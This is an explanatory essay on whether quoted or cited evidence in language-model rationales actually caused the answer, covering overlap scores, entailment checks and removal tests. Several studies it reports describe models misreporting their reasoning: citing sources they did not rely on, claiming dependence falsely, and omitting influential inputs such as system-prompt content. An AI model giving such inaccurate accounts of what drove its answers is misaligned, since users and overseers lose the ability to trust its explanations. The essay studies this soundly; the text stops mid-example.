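# Does quoting the evidence show that the evidence caused the answer?

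## What it means for quoted evidence to have caused an answer

Large language models often answer a question from a text supplied by the user or a search system, and quote that text to justify the answer. Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, then asks what the capital of Uganda is. The model answers "Kampala" and quotes the passage. The answer is right and the quotation is accurate, but the model learned this fact in training and would have given the same answer without the passage. The accuracy of the quotation therefore does not establish that the passage caused the answer.

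The Uganda question comes from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which studies what determines whether a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attaches a citation. The model receives a single text that begins with instructions to use the document and cite it if it contains relevant information, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation otherwise, and never to cite information that did not come from the document. The one-sentence document and the question follow, and the text ends with the first words of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is", which the model must continue. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search the web or a company's files before answering, build their prompts in much the same way, with more and longer documents.

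The word "Kampala" could come from the document, from parametric memory (what the model learned in training and can state without the supplied text), or from another cue in the prompt, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably Kampala. Van Dort and Heuss point out that the output can be identical in each case.

A model's rationale is the text that gives its reasons for an answer. When the rationale comes before the answer, it is usually called a chain of thought. A rationale may contain quotations, which are words copied from the input, and citations, which are markers or names that point to a source, whether or not copied words accompany them. The Uganda experiment involved only citation markers.

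It matters whether the rationale comes before or after the answer, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text so far. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. Whatever is on the board can affect what the person writes next, so a rationale that precedes the answer can shape it. But the rationale may not explain the answer, because the person may do several calculations mentally and write down only a result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker misreads. A quotation that follows the answer cannot have shaped it, although the passage it quotes may have.

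### Support and use

A passage supports a claim when a reader could infer the claim from the passage, whatever the model did. A model used a passage when the passage affected how the model produced the answer. Anyone who has the passage and the claim can check support, but checking use requires some knowledge of the model.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply the distinction to citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document is also among those the model retrieved and had a causal impact on the statement. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany with two documents in its prompt, one saying that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation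 is correct and faithful. If the model already knew the answer and looked for a document that agreed, it may cite the same document, but the citation is then correct and unfaithful. It may also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, and that citation is neither correct nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for settling on an answer first and attaching a source afterwards. They think this is common, based on an experiment in which they planted an answer's words in other documents.

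Under these conditions, a citation must be correct to be faithful. Van Dort and Heuss define faithfulness by use alone, so a citation is faithful when the model's internal computation drew on the cited document to construct the answer. This narrower sense is easier to work with because a model can draw on a document and misread it. The citation would then accurately show where the answer came from, even though the document doesn't support the answer.

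This field has no settled vocabulary, and the name of a measure can be misleading. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing the evidence behind generated answers, scores "citation fidelity" by comparing the titles a model cites with the titles that should support the answer. This measures whether the model cited suitable documents, and the score would be the same if the model had ignored them all when writing its answer. *ProvenAI* separately measures "resource influence", which is whether removing a document changes the answer or the pattern of citations. But a document whose removal changes only the citations also counts as influential, even though the answer did not depend on it.

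Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) use a more general pair of terms in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution links an output to sources that support it. The source may contain the output word for word, or the output may paraphrase the source or follow logically from it. Contributive attribution links an output to sources that influenced the model in producing it. Worledge and colleagues define it mainly for training data, by asking what a model trained without the source would have done, and they note that one can also ask what the output would have been if the source had been left out of the prompt.

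They also observe that corroborative attribution does not depend on the model. If a different model had written the same output, the same sources would corroborate it. Suppose two models read a passage that names the capital of Uganda, answer "Kampala" and quote the same sentence, but only one of them could have answered correctly without the passage. Their corroborative attribution is identical, but their contributive attribution may well differ, since only the other model needed the passage. A verbatim quotation passes the strictest corroborative test, but that test only compares the output with the source, so it does not show that the source caused the answer.

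Philosophers have asked the same question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favor, but the government may have acted because a few of its members held shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stood to profit. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, sets out Donald Davidson's argument from such cases. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Davidson concluded that the word "because" in such explanations has to be causal. Evidence that supports an answer is like a reason someone has, and evidence used to reach the answer is like a reason someone acts on. Davidson also saw that a reason can cause an action without the person acting for that reason. His example is a climber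 who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip without choosing to. Similarly, a remark about Berlin's nightlife might cause a model to answer "Berlin" without supporting that answer.

### Three causal routes

Evidence in a prompt may influence the answer directly, so that the model takes the name from the passage regardless of what the rationale says. It may influence the answer through the rationale, when the model copies the relevant sentence into its chain of thought and works from the copy. Or it may influence only the rationale, when the model quotes the passage but gets the answer from somewhere else. The first two can happen together.

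Researchers separate the routes with causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics that splits the effect of one thing on another into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to language models with the reasoning chain as the thing in between. To adapt the idea to quoted evidence, let X₀ be the prompt without the passage and X₁ the prompt with it. Let R₀ and R₁ be the rationales the model writes for each, and let P(X, R) be the probability of the answer when the model has prompt X and rationale R in front of it. Then:

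- direct effect = P(X₁, R₀) − P(X₀, R₀)
- indirect effect = P(X₀, R₁) − P(X₀, R₀)

The researcher measures the direct effect by adding the passage to the prompt while keeping the rationale the model wrote without it (R₀). To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the passage out and pastes in the rationale the model wrote with it (R₁). The passage has influenced only the rationale when R₁ quotes it, R₀ does not, and the probability of the answer is the same for every pairing of prompt and rationale.

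A rationale can carry the influence of something it never mentions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues this about hints, which are cues in the prompt that point to a particular answer. An unmentioned hint may change which considerations appear in the rationale, and those considerations may then change the answer. If a rationale doesn't quote a source, that is therefore poor evidence that the source had no effect, or that its effect bypassed the rationale.

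Conversely, a plausible rationale can have almost no influence of its own. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found this in some settings. It overwrote the internal states of models from several families at the tokens of the rationale, then compared the loss in performance with the loss from overwriting matched control states. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their rationales more than larger models without that tuning, so a result for one model or task is weak evidence about another.

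Van Dort and Heuss found signs of the third route in citations. Whether their model cited the document depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same entity, such as "Uganda", and much less on the model's internal representation of the answer. They suggest that the citation may come from a process running in parallel to the one that produces the answer. This is a plausible reading of their results, but they did not trace how the model produced the answer.

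### Use as a difference to the answer

Researchers commonly define use with a counterfactual, where the model used the passage if its answer would have been different without it. Models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single rerun proves little. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) therefore compares each answer with four that the model gave without the information in question. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a different answer. Worledge and colleagues discuss a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. A source contributed if removing it changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content.

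The definition has a known difficulty with redundant evidence, where two sources are each sufficient for the same answer. The model's memory can be one of them. In the Kampala case, the answer stays the same when the passage is removed, so by this definition the model did not use the passage, even if it took the name from there on that occasion. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, they expect the model either to give a different statement or to reach the same one another way, such as from other evidence or its memory. That is sensible, but it means an unchanged answer shows only that the passage was unnecessary, not whether the model drew on it.

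### Quoted or not, used or not

Quotation and use can come apart in both directions. The table gives an example of each combination, with use in the counterfactual sense.

| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| **Quoted or cited** | A memo gives the date of next month's staff meeting, which the model could not know from training. The model quotes the memo and gives the date. | The model quotes the passage about Kampala but would have answered "Kampala" without it. |
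| **Not quoted or cited** | A note in a file's metadata suggests an answer. The model adopts it and does not mention the note. | The prompt also contains a sentence about the capital of Peru. The model neither mentions it nor needs it. |

The Kampala cell is a false attribution, in which the model names a source that the answer did not depend on. *Did the Model Use That?* reports 142 of these among 2,121 scored responses from training experiments in which models state what they relied on. These statements name information without quoting it verbatim. In 48 of the 50 false attributions that an annotator examined, the model would have given the answer anyway, though each one ended with the sentence "I would not have given this answer without it". Nearly all the errors arose where the information and the answer agreed. When they agreed, models credited 19% of the information that had made no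 difference, compared with 0.4% when they did not. Agreement also makes a passage quotable, so false attributions are most likely where a quotation looks most convincing.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) found a similar pattern with citation markers. The experiment replaced a fact in every passage that contained it, so a model that still stated the original fact must have recalled it from memory. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims from memory carried a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims that came from the passages. The exact rates deserve little weight because the models are small by present standards and each made only 35 to 70 claims from memory, but the similarity between the two kinds of claim is harder to dismiss. Because of the replacement, every passage cited for a claim from memory contradicted it, so a reader who checked would have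 caught the error. In the Kampala case, the passage and the memory agree, so checking the passage would not reveal whether the answer came from memory.

An omission occurs when a model leaves out a source that affected its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* counted 197 omissions, more than the number of false attributions. In every omission the annotator examined, the model had declared that it relied on nothing, so a reader would have no quotation to check and no hint that there was a source to look for. In some of these cases, the source was in metadata or in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from the user.

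## What word-overlap scores measure

A reader checks a quotation by looking for the same words in the source. An overlap score expresses this comparison as a number. These scores are popular with researchers because a program can compute them for thousands of answers without access to the model. They differ in what they count as shared and in what they divide that count by.

### The main scores

Let X be the set of distinct words in the input and R the set of distinct words in the rationale, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Let q be a quotation from the rationale. Vertical bars denote the size of a set or the length of a string.

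- Exact substring match = 1 if q occurs in the input as an unbroken run of characters, and 0 otherwise.
- Fuzzy string match = 100 × the highest value of LCS(q, w) / |q|, where w is any stretch of the input as long as q. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, with or without gaps.
- Jaccard similarity = |X ∩ R| / |X ∪ R|, the number of words in both texts divided by the number of words in either.
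- Share of rationale words found in the input = |X ∩ R| / |R|.
- ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n), where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words and L is their longest common subsequence, counted in words.

Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) use the fuzzy formula in *EVIGEN*, a system that explains clinical predictions. They accept a quotation that scores 90 or more.

Suppose the input is "The patient has silver hair and light skin" and the rationale is "The silver hair and light skin suggest Griscelli syndrome", a rare inherited disorder that lightens the hair and skin. The input has eight words, the rationale has nine, and they share six.

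| Score | Text compared with the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact substring match | "silver hair and light skin" | 1 |
| Exact substring match | "The silver hair and light skin" | 0 |
| Fuzzy string match | "The silver hair and light skin" | 93 |
| Jaccard similarity | Whole rationale | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| Share of rationale words found in the input | Whole rationale | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | Whole rationale | 12/17 = 0.71 |

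Adding "The" to the quotation breaks the exact match, because "patient has" comes after "The" in the input. The fuzzy match tolerates this, but it also tolerates more serious changes. A 40-character quotation with one wrong digit still scores 97.5.

Replacing "Griscelli" with "Marfan", the name of a connective-tissue disorder that does not explain silver hair, changes none of the results in the table, because the two texts still share six words and the rationale still has nine. The same is true of any other one-word name that is not in the input, so the scores do not depend on which of these names the model gives as its answer.

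Jaccard similarity also falls when the input is longer, even if the rationale repeats the same words from it. If the two findings came from a medical record with 1,000 distinct words, including only six of the rationale's nine, the same rationale would score 6/1,003, or 0.006. Jaccard is therefore better suited to comparing texts of similar length, such as two rationales from the same model. The share of rationale words found in the input would still be 6/9. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) introduced this score as K-Precision, because a good answer need not repeat the whole passage.

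### Entailment checking

A sentence can share every word with the input and still be false. "The patient has silver skin and light hair" has a Jaccard similarity of 1 with the example input. "Silvery hair, pale complexion" is accurate, but only one of its four words appears in the input. Quoting exactly doesn't prevent this error either, since "history of seizures" matches a note that reads "no history of seizures".

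Entailment checking estimates whether a passage supports a claim by comparing their meanings instead of their words. The checker is usually a classifier trained on sentence pairs labeled by people, but researchers also prompt language models to do this. A good checker would reject the sentence about silver skin and accept the one about a pale complexion. With enough medical knowledge, it could also rate Griscelli syndrome as a better fit for the findings than Marfan syndrome.

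In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, annotators judged whether passages supported 544 answers from four models. The study then measured how closely automatic scores agreed with the annotators' judgments, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. K-Precision, a word-overlap score, reached 0.50, close to the 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge. A method that combined generated questions with entailment checking reached 0.29, and a classifier trained to detect unsupported statements reached 0.11. These checkers date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may be different today. Overlap was a reasonable guide to support in this setting, where most answers restated the passage. It is least reliable when an answer keeps most of the passage's wording but changes a detail. For example, one model repeated a passage about dragonflies but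 raised their average cruising speed from about 10 miles per hour to "10-15".

Some researchers call the result of an entailment check "faithfulness". *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) does this and also treats a larger share of copied word sequences as a sign that the model integrated more of the supplied knowledge into its response. The score isn't enough to establish this, because a model that had already learned the facts in training could produce the same sequences.

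### Why the same score can have different causes

Two models could write the same Griscelli rationale even if only one of them needed the findings to reach its answer, just as two models quoted the same sentence about Kampala. Every overlap score is computed from only the input and the rationale, so both models would get the same score and no threshold could separate them. An entailment checker couldn't separate them either, because it also receives only those two texts.

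A similar problem arises when researchers check whether a model's answer agrees with its intermediate steps. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model can take a shortcut from the input to an answer that happens to agree with those steps. The paper therefore counts a model as relying on the steps only if its answer still agrees with them after researchers alter them.

An overlap score could still be statistical evidence of use. Suppose researchers delete the quoted passages from a large sample of prompts and find that answers with high overlap change more often than answers with low overlap. For that model and that kind of question, a high score would then make it more likely that the model used the passage. Without the deletions, researchers would not know whether high scores are correlated with use.

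Such a link might not hold if developers trained the model to score higher. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a related link, between overlap and correct answers. They measured the share of short token sequences in a rationale that also occur in the input. (With three-word sequences, the Griscelli rationale scores 3/7.) In most models they examined, copying was more concentrated on the relevant parts of the input when the answer was correct. They then trained three models with a reward for overlap with those parts, added to the usual reward for correct answers. The models did worse than with the usual reward alone. The largest loss was 8.3 points, averaged over five long-input benchmarks.

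In the model whose rationales Fang and colleagues measured, this reward slightly increased copying and doubled the length of the rationales on one benchmark. Adding a penalty for copying irrelevant text reversed the losses. The researchers did not test whether the models used the text they copied, but the results show that a pattern found among existing answers can stop holding once it becomes a training target.

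They also describe a model that had to find the most frequent words in a long list. It copied the list into its rationale until it ran out of tokens. The overlap was 97.6%, but the copied text couldn't have caused an answer because the model never gave one.

*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) uses string matching to reward models that recognize emotions. A model gets credit when the words it cites occur in a pool of evidence, with a looser match for doubtful cases. It would get the same credit if it added the citation after choosing its answer.

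The argument has an exception when a model's design restricts what it can use. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) describes a classifier that makes a separate prediction from each sentence of a document, together with the question or claim. It outputs the most confident prediction and presents the sentence behind it as the rationale. No other sentence contributed to that prediction, so the rationale must be the evidence the classifier used. On a fact-checking dataset, the classifier was about as accurate as a standard model that read the whole document (both about 90%).

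Even with this design, the classifier might rely mostly on the question and very little on the selected sentence. On a dataset where every question requires several sentences, the version limited to one sentence was nearly as accurate as the standard model (67% against 68%). Without training on annotated evidence, it selected a relevant sentence only about a third of the time, and this figure varied greatly between training runs. It was probably relying on patterns in the questions and answers.

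### Overlap scores in medical research

EviGen predicts outcomes such as death within a year of leaving the hospital. A trained predictor selects passages from the patient's record and computes a probability. A language model then receives the probability and passages and writes a rationale with five factors, each with a verbatim quotation. Li and colleagues define faithfulness as support by evidence in the record and test it in two stages. A program uses the fuzzy score to check that each quotation matches the note it cites. GPT-4o then judges whether the reasoning follows from the quotations. The rationale counts as faithful only if it passes all 22 checks.

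This is a demanding test of support, but it does not test what caused the prediction. The language model received the probability before writing anything, so its quotations cannot have influenced that probability. The selected passages may have influenced it, and Li and colleagues have separate evidence for this. They reran the predictor on only the five passages with the highest attribution scores, and it distinguished patients who died from those who survived almost as well as before. Its AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.868, compared with 0.871 for the full system. With five passages chosen for similarity to a list of known risk factors, the AUC was 0.661. This suggests that the highly ranked passages contained most of the useful information, although it doesn't show that each quoted passage mattered for each patient.

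In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count citations instead of matching words. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer medical exam questions, and had language models count how often its reasoning linked a concrete finding, such as a lab value, to a medical inference. They call this count "case-grounded evidence citation density". The training did not reward the count directly. It gave 10 points for a correct answer, 1 for the required format, 0.5 for a conclusion that referred back to the model's own reasoning, and 0.5 for staying on task and in one language.

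On one set of exam questions, this training produced an average of 5.4 such citations per answer, compared with 1.5 when the reward covered only accuracy and a general format. Accuracy was also higher, at 55% compared with 50%. The model may have used the case details more, or it may have learned to mention them more often. Gu and colleagues report no test in which they removed or changed a finding, so their results fit both explanations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of how researchers grade medical reasoning, makes the general point that matching a reference text is not causal reasoning.

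A score can be perfect even when the evidence is meaningless. In *Reading the Mask*, Sharma, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed descriptions of breast tumors from MRI scans, such as their shape and how quickly they took up contrast dye. A language model then turned each list of descriptors into prose. Their faithfulness score is the fraction of items on the list that the prose expresses correctly. A program checks this by searching for terms from a fixed vocabulary, so the score is closely related to word overlap, though it doesn't count all shared words.

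The program found 21,080 of 21,084 items in 3,012 rationales. The four mismatches came from one sentence that appeared in four cases. The sentence correctly stated that the tumor showed medium and not fast uptake, but the program cannot handle negation and recorded "fast". Sharma and colleagues then shuffled the descriptors at random, so that the lists no longer made clinical sense, and had the model write new rationales. These scored 1.000. They conclude that the score measures how well the text states the list, not whether the list is right.

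The descriptors did shape the model's rationales in this study. In 575 trials, Sharma and colleagues changed one descriptor and asked for a new rationale, and the change appeared in the text every time. The matching score alone could not have shown this. The trials don't show what causes a diagnosis, because the researchers had instructed the model not to give one.

### What quotation does achieve

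A verbatim quotation is easy to check, and the check often finds errors. When Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complete hospital records, only 9% of its rationales passed the source check. When they gave it passages selected by EviGen instead, 73% passed. Many of these errors would have gone unnoticed if the model had paraphrased, because a program cannot search the record for a paraphrase.

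Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested how reliably GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote. They took 300 items from each of five datasets and asked the models to quote evidence from a document and then label the document, for example by deciding whether a scientific abstract supports a claim. They counted a response as a failure only if it contained no genuine quotation, so the failure rates miss responses that mixed real quotations with invented ones. On three datasets, the models failed in less than 5% of cases. On a dataset of scientific articles, GPT-4 failed in 40% of cases and Gemini in 25%, possibly because the documents were long. Both models are now several generations old.

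Elbakian and Carton also compared the quotations with evidence that human annotators had marked. Their score, F1, is 1 when the two match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.76 when GPT-4 labeled scientific claims correctly and 0.11 when it labeled them incorrectly. For personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the averages were 0.85 and 0.15. On a dataset of health questions, they were 0.37 and 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance.

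The way the datasets were annotated may explain part of the large gaps. Annotators marked evidence only in comments that they considered attacks, so a model that mistakes a harmless comment for an attack will always quote text that nobody marked. A mismatch also doesn't always mean that the model made an error. GPT-4 missed most of the annotators' evidence in 50 of the scientific articles. In 38 of those, it still gave the right label when the researchers deleted the annotators' evidence, presumably because the article contained other evidence for the same conclusion.

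Elbakian and Carton distinguish internal faithfulness, which concerns how the model reached its prediction, from external faithfulness, which concerns whether a wrong explanation is a sign of a wrong prediction. They study only external faithfulness. A bad quotation can be a useful warning about an answer even if the model did not rely on the quotation.

Links to the source can also save readers time. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighted chain of thought, which prompts a model to mark key facts in the question and the places in its answer that refer to them. Readers see these as matching colored highlights. The marked parts of the answer need not be verbatim quotations.

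The researchers chose 120 answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, half of them correct. They recruited 63 students, who each judged whether ten answers were correct and had at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw them without.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
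| Students' accuracy when the model was correct | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Students' accuracy when the model was incorrect | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights were about 24% faster, and better at recognizing correct answers. But they accepted 45% of the incorrect answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Individual results varied widely, so the exact differences are uncertain. If the measured differences are accurate, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and even then the reader would miss more of the model's mistakes.

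## Removing the quoted evidence and asking again

A removal test deletes or masks part of the input, repeats the question and checks whether the answer changes. Unlike an overlap score, it can show whether the model needed the sentence about Kampala to produce its answer.

### The procedure

To test one quotation, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Ask the question with the full input, and record the answer and the span of text that the rationale quotes.
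2. Delete that span from the input, or replace it with a placeholder.
3. Ask again several times, letting the model write a new rationale each time.
4. Ask the same number of times with the full input, to see how much the answer varies anyway.
5. Put the quoted span back, remove an unquoted span of similar length, and ask the same number of times.

Suppose the original answer appears in 19 of 20 runs with the full input, in 18 of 20 with an unquoted span of the same length removed, and in 7 of 20 with the quoted span removed. Removing the quoted span lowers the count by 12 and removing the unquoted span lowers it by 1, so the content of the quotation accounts for roughly 11 of the 20 runs.

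The unquoted span matters because removing any text also shortens the input and moves everything after the gap, as *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out. Part of any measured change may therefore come from these side effects rather than from the missing content.

Answers sometimes change even when the evidence is still there. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) deleted text at random from passages in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. When the evidence survived, 5% of gpt-6-luna's right answers became wrong, compared with 28% when the deletions damaged the evidence. For another model, the figures were 11% and 35%. Without a control, researchers would have blamed the loss of evidence for too many of these errors. The comparison is rough because short pieces of evidence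 are more likely to survive random deletion than long ones, so the two groups contain different questions.

Since the model writes a new rationale after each removal, the test measures the passage's total effect on the answer, including any effect through the rationale. In the earlier notation, it compares P(X₁, R₁) with P(X₀, R₀). A changed answer therefore shows that the passage affected the answer, but not whether quoting it had any effect.

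### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers often measure how much the model's confidence changes, rather than whether its answer changes. The usual formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the text that justifies each label. Let x be the full input, r the part under test, and m(x) the probability that the model gives its original answer given x.

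- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90% confident with a full medical record, 50% confident without the findings it quoted, and 85% confident with those findings alone. Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence from removing the findings, is 0.40, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only the findings, is 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score suggests that the quoted findings influenced the answer. A negative score means the model became more confident without them, which would be odd if they were the reason for the answer. A low sufficiency score is better because it means the findings alone left the model nearly as confident as the full record did.

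These scores also need a control. DeYoung and colleagues tested a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked the words in each review with LIME, which estimates the importance of words by varying the input. Removing the top-ranked words gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for words chosen at random. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, where the classifier performed poorly, the figures were 0.03 and 0.00. An algorithm selected the words in both tests, so the results do not concern quotations that a model wrote.

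A good sufficiency score by itself is weak evidence that the model used the quoted evidence. A model that already knows the answer will be as confident with the quoted evidence alone as with the full input, and just as confident with no passage at all. Li and colleagues tested sufficiency by rerunning their clinical predictor on five selected passages, and the result was informative mainly because the predictor did much worse on five other passages.

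### Exact quotations in medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied a removal test to verbatim quotations. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 were given the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to answer in at most five steps, each with a short reason and an exact, unbroken quotation from the question.

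The paper describes the experiment as removing reasoning steps, but its example prompts show that the researchers removed the quoted words from the question. They replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and had the model answer the altered question. The experiment therefore tests whether the quoted evidence was necessary, not whether the written reasoning caused the answer.

| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Removals that made a right answer wrong | Removals that made a wrong answer right |
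|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 11% | 9% | 22% |

These percentages are averages over questions. The second-to-last column covers only the questions that the model originally got right, and the last column covers only those it got wrong. About one quotation in ten was individually necessary for the answer, and the 95% confidence intervals for the three models all fall between 6% and 17%.

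Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, because the rates in the last column are higher than those in the column before it. But ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and only 8 wrong. Five percent of 92 is 4.6, and 31% of 8 is 2.5, so removals did more harm than good overall. This fits the drop in its accuracy from 92% to 90%. The other two models also became less accurate, with Claude falling from 86% to 78% and Gemini from 89% to 84%. (The paper's text puts Claude's drop at 1 point, but its table gives 8, which is what the other rates imply.)

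The study reports no repeated runs on the unchanged questions and no removals of unquoted text. Models often have low confidence in their wrong answers, so some of those answers might have changed if the researchers had asked the same questions again. The true share of necessary quotations could therefore be below 10%.

However, a quotation can contribute to an answer without being necessary. One question describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", which the researchers then redacted. But the next sentence of the question still mentioned "his bacterial infections", and even without that, the silver hair and the blood cells would have pointed to the same diagnosis.

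Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on causal influence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* makes the same criticism, noting that the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question. Afolabi's study is good evidence that readers shouldn't assume each quotation was necessary, but much weaker evidence that the models ignored what they quoted.

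Other inputs give very different results. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave models five retrieved passages per question and asked which ones they had used, so this experiment concerns citations. Where possible, the researchers removed a passage that the model had cited and the dataset also listed as supporting evidence.

Removing the quoted passage lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, from 58.5% to 28.5% on 200 questions. With no passages, it scored 22%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions. Adding a second copy of the passage left Qwen's accuracy at 58.5%, so the change in input length probably didn't cause the drop. A whole passage contains much more information than a short medical phrase, and the remaining passages often could not replace it. The share of citations that pass a removal test therefore depends on the input as well as the model.

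### News articles and forecasts

A removal test can also show whether the rationale changes with the answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), a model trained to forecast world events. Given a question and news articles, the model writes a rationale, a short answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers removed whole articles, whether or not the rationale cited or quoted them.

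They removed one article at a time, for a total of 1,303 removals across 354 questions. For every prompt, they sampled three forecasts and averaged the stated probabilities. They also reran the original prompts in the same way and measured the change in the forecast as the difference between the two averages.

They measured the change in the rationale with an overlap score that combines Jaccard similarity with a comparison of character sequences. They first compared the three rationales for each original prompt with one another to see how much the wording varied by chance. They counted a removal as changing the rationale only if the wording differed by more than it did by chance.

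Removals that moved the forecast further tended to change the rationale more, but the correlation was only 0.215, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. This may be partly because the model has largely settled on a forecast before it writes the rationale, as forced answering in a larger model from the same family suggests. The removal moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the rationale changed no more than it would have by chance.

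The 107 cases suggest that something the rationale didn't mention influenced the answer. They don't show whether the passages that a rationale does quote affected the answer.

The 23% figure is uncertain. With only three forecasts per prompt, chance could move the average by more than 5 points fairly often. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs, about 35% of comparisons would pass this threshold even if the missing article had no influence, which matches the share that passed in the experiment (460 of 1,303). The real variation may be smaller, but some of the 460 cases are probably noise, and an unchanged rationale in those cases would not be a sign of concealment.

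The measures could also miss real changes. An overlap score may drop only slightly when the conclusion is reversed if the rest of the wording stays the same. And because the researchers compared only the stated probabilities, removing the evidence would count as having no effect if the answer changed but its probability stayed the same.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to predict whether a forecast would be correct. They tested it on the 1,303 removals and on 489 cases in which they added a misleading article. The sizes of the changes in the probe's estimate and in the stated probability had a correlation of 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the rationale did not change, they moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

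This suggests that the model's internal state contained information about the change that was not in the rationale. But 0.565 is not directly comparable with 0.215, because 0.215 covers only removals. Some agreement between the probe and the stated probability is also to be expected, because both estimate the chance that the forecast is correct, and random differences between runs could move both in the same direction.

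The results were different for the added articles. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and used a language model to judge whether EF-8B mentioned the article.

| What EF-8B did with the misleading article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Followed it and cited it | 81.2% |
| Followed it without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Mentioned it but resisted it | 14.7% |

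EF-8B was easy to mislead, but its rationales usually cited the false article. The table may slightly overstate how often they did, because it counts a question as citing the article if any of its three rationales did. When each rationale is counted separately, 3.8% of those that followed the article didn't cite it.

The contrast may arise because a new article making a surprising claim gives the model something specific to discuss, while removing one article among several may only shift the balance of evidence. The 23% and 2.5% figures also measure different behaviors, because the removal experiment compared the wording of entire rationales and the injection experiment looked for a mention of one article.

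### Redundant evidence

In the other 843 removals, the forecast moved by 5 points or less. This doesn't show that EF-8B ignored those articles, since news articles often repeat one another. A simplified example shows how redundancy can defeat a removal test. Suppose two passages each state the answer to a question, and the model gives that answer with these probabilities:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
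|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 |
| 1 only | 0.93 |
| 2 only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

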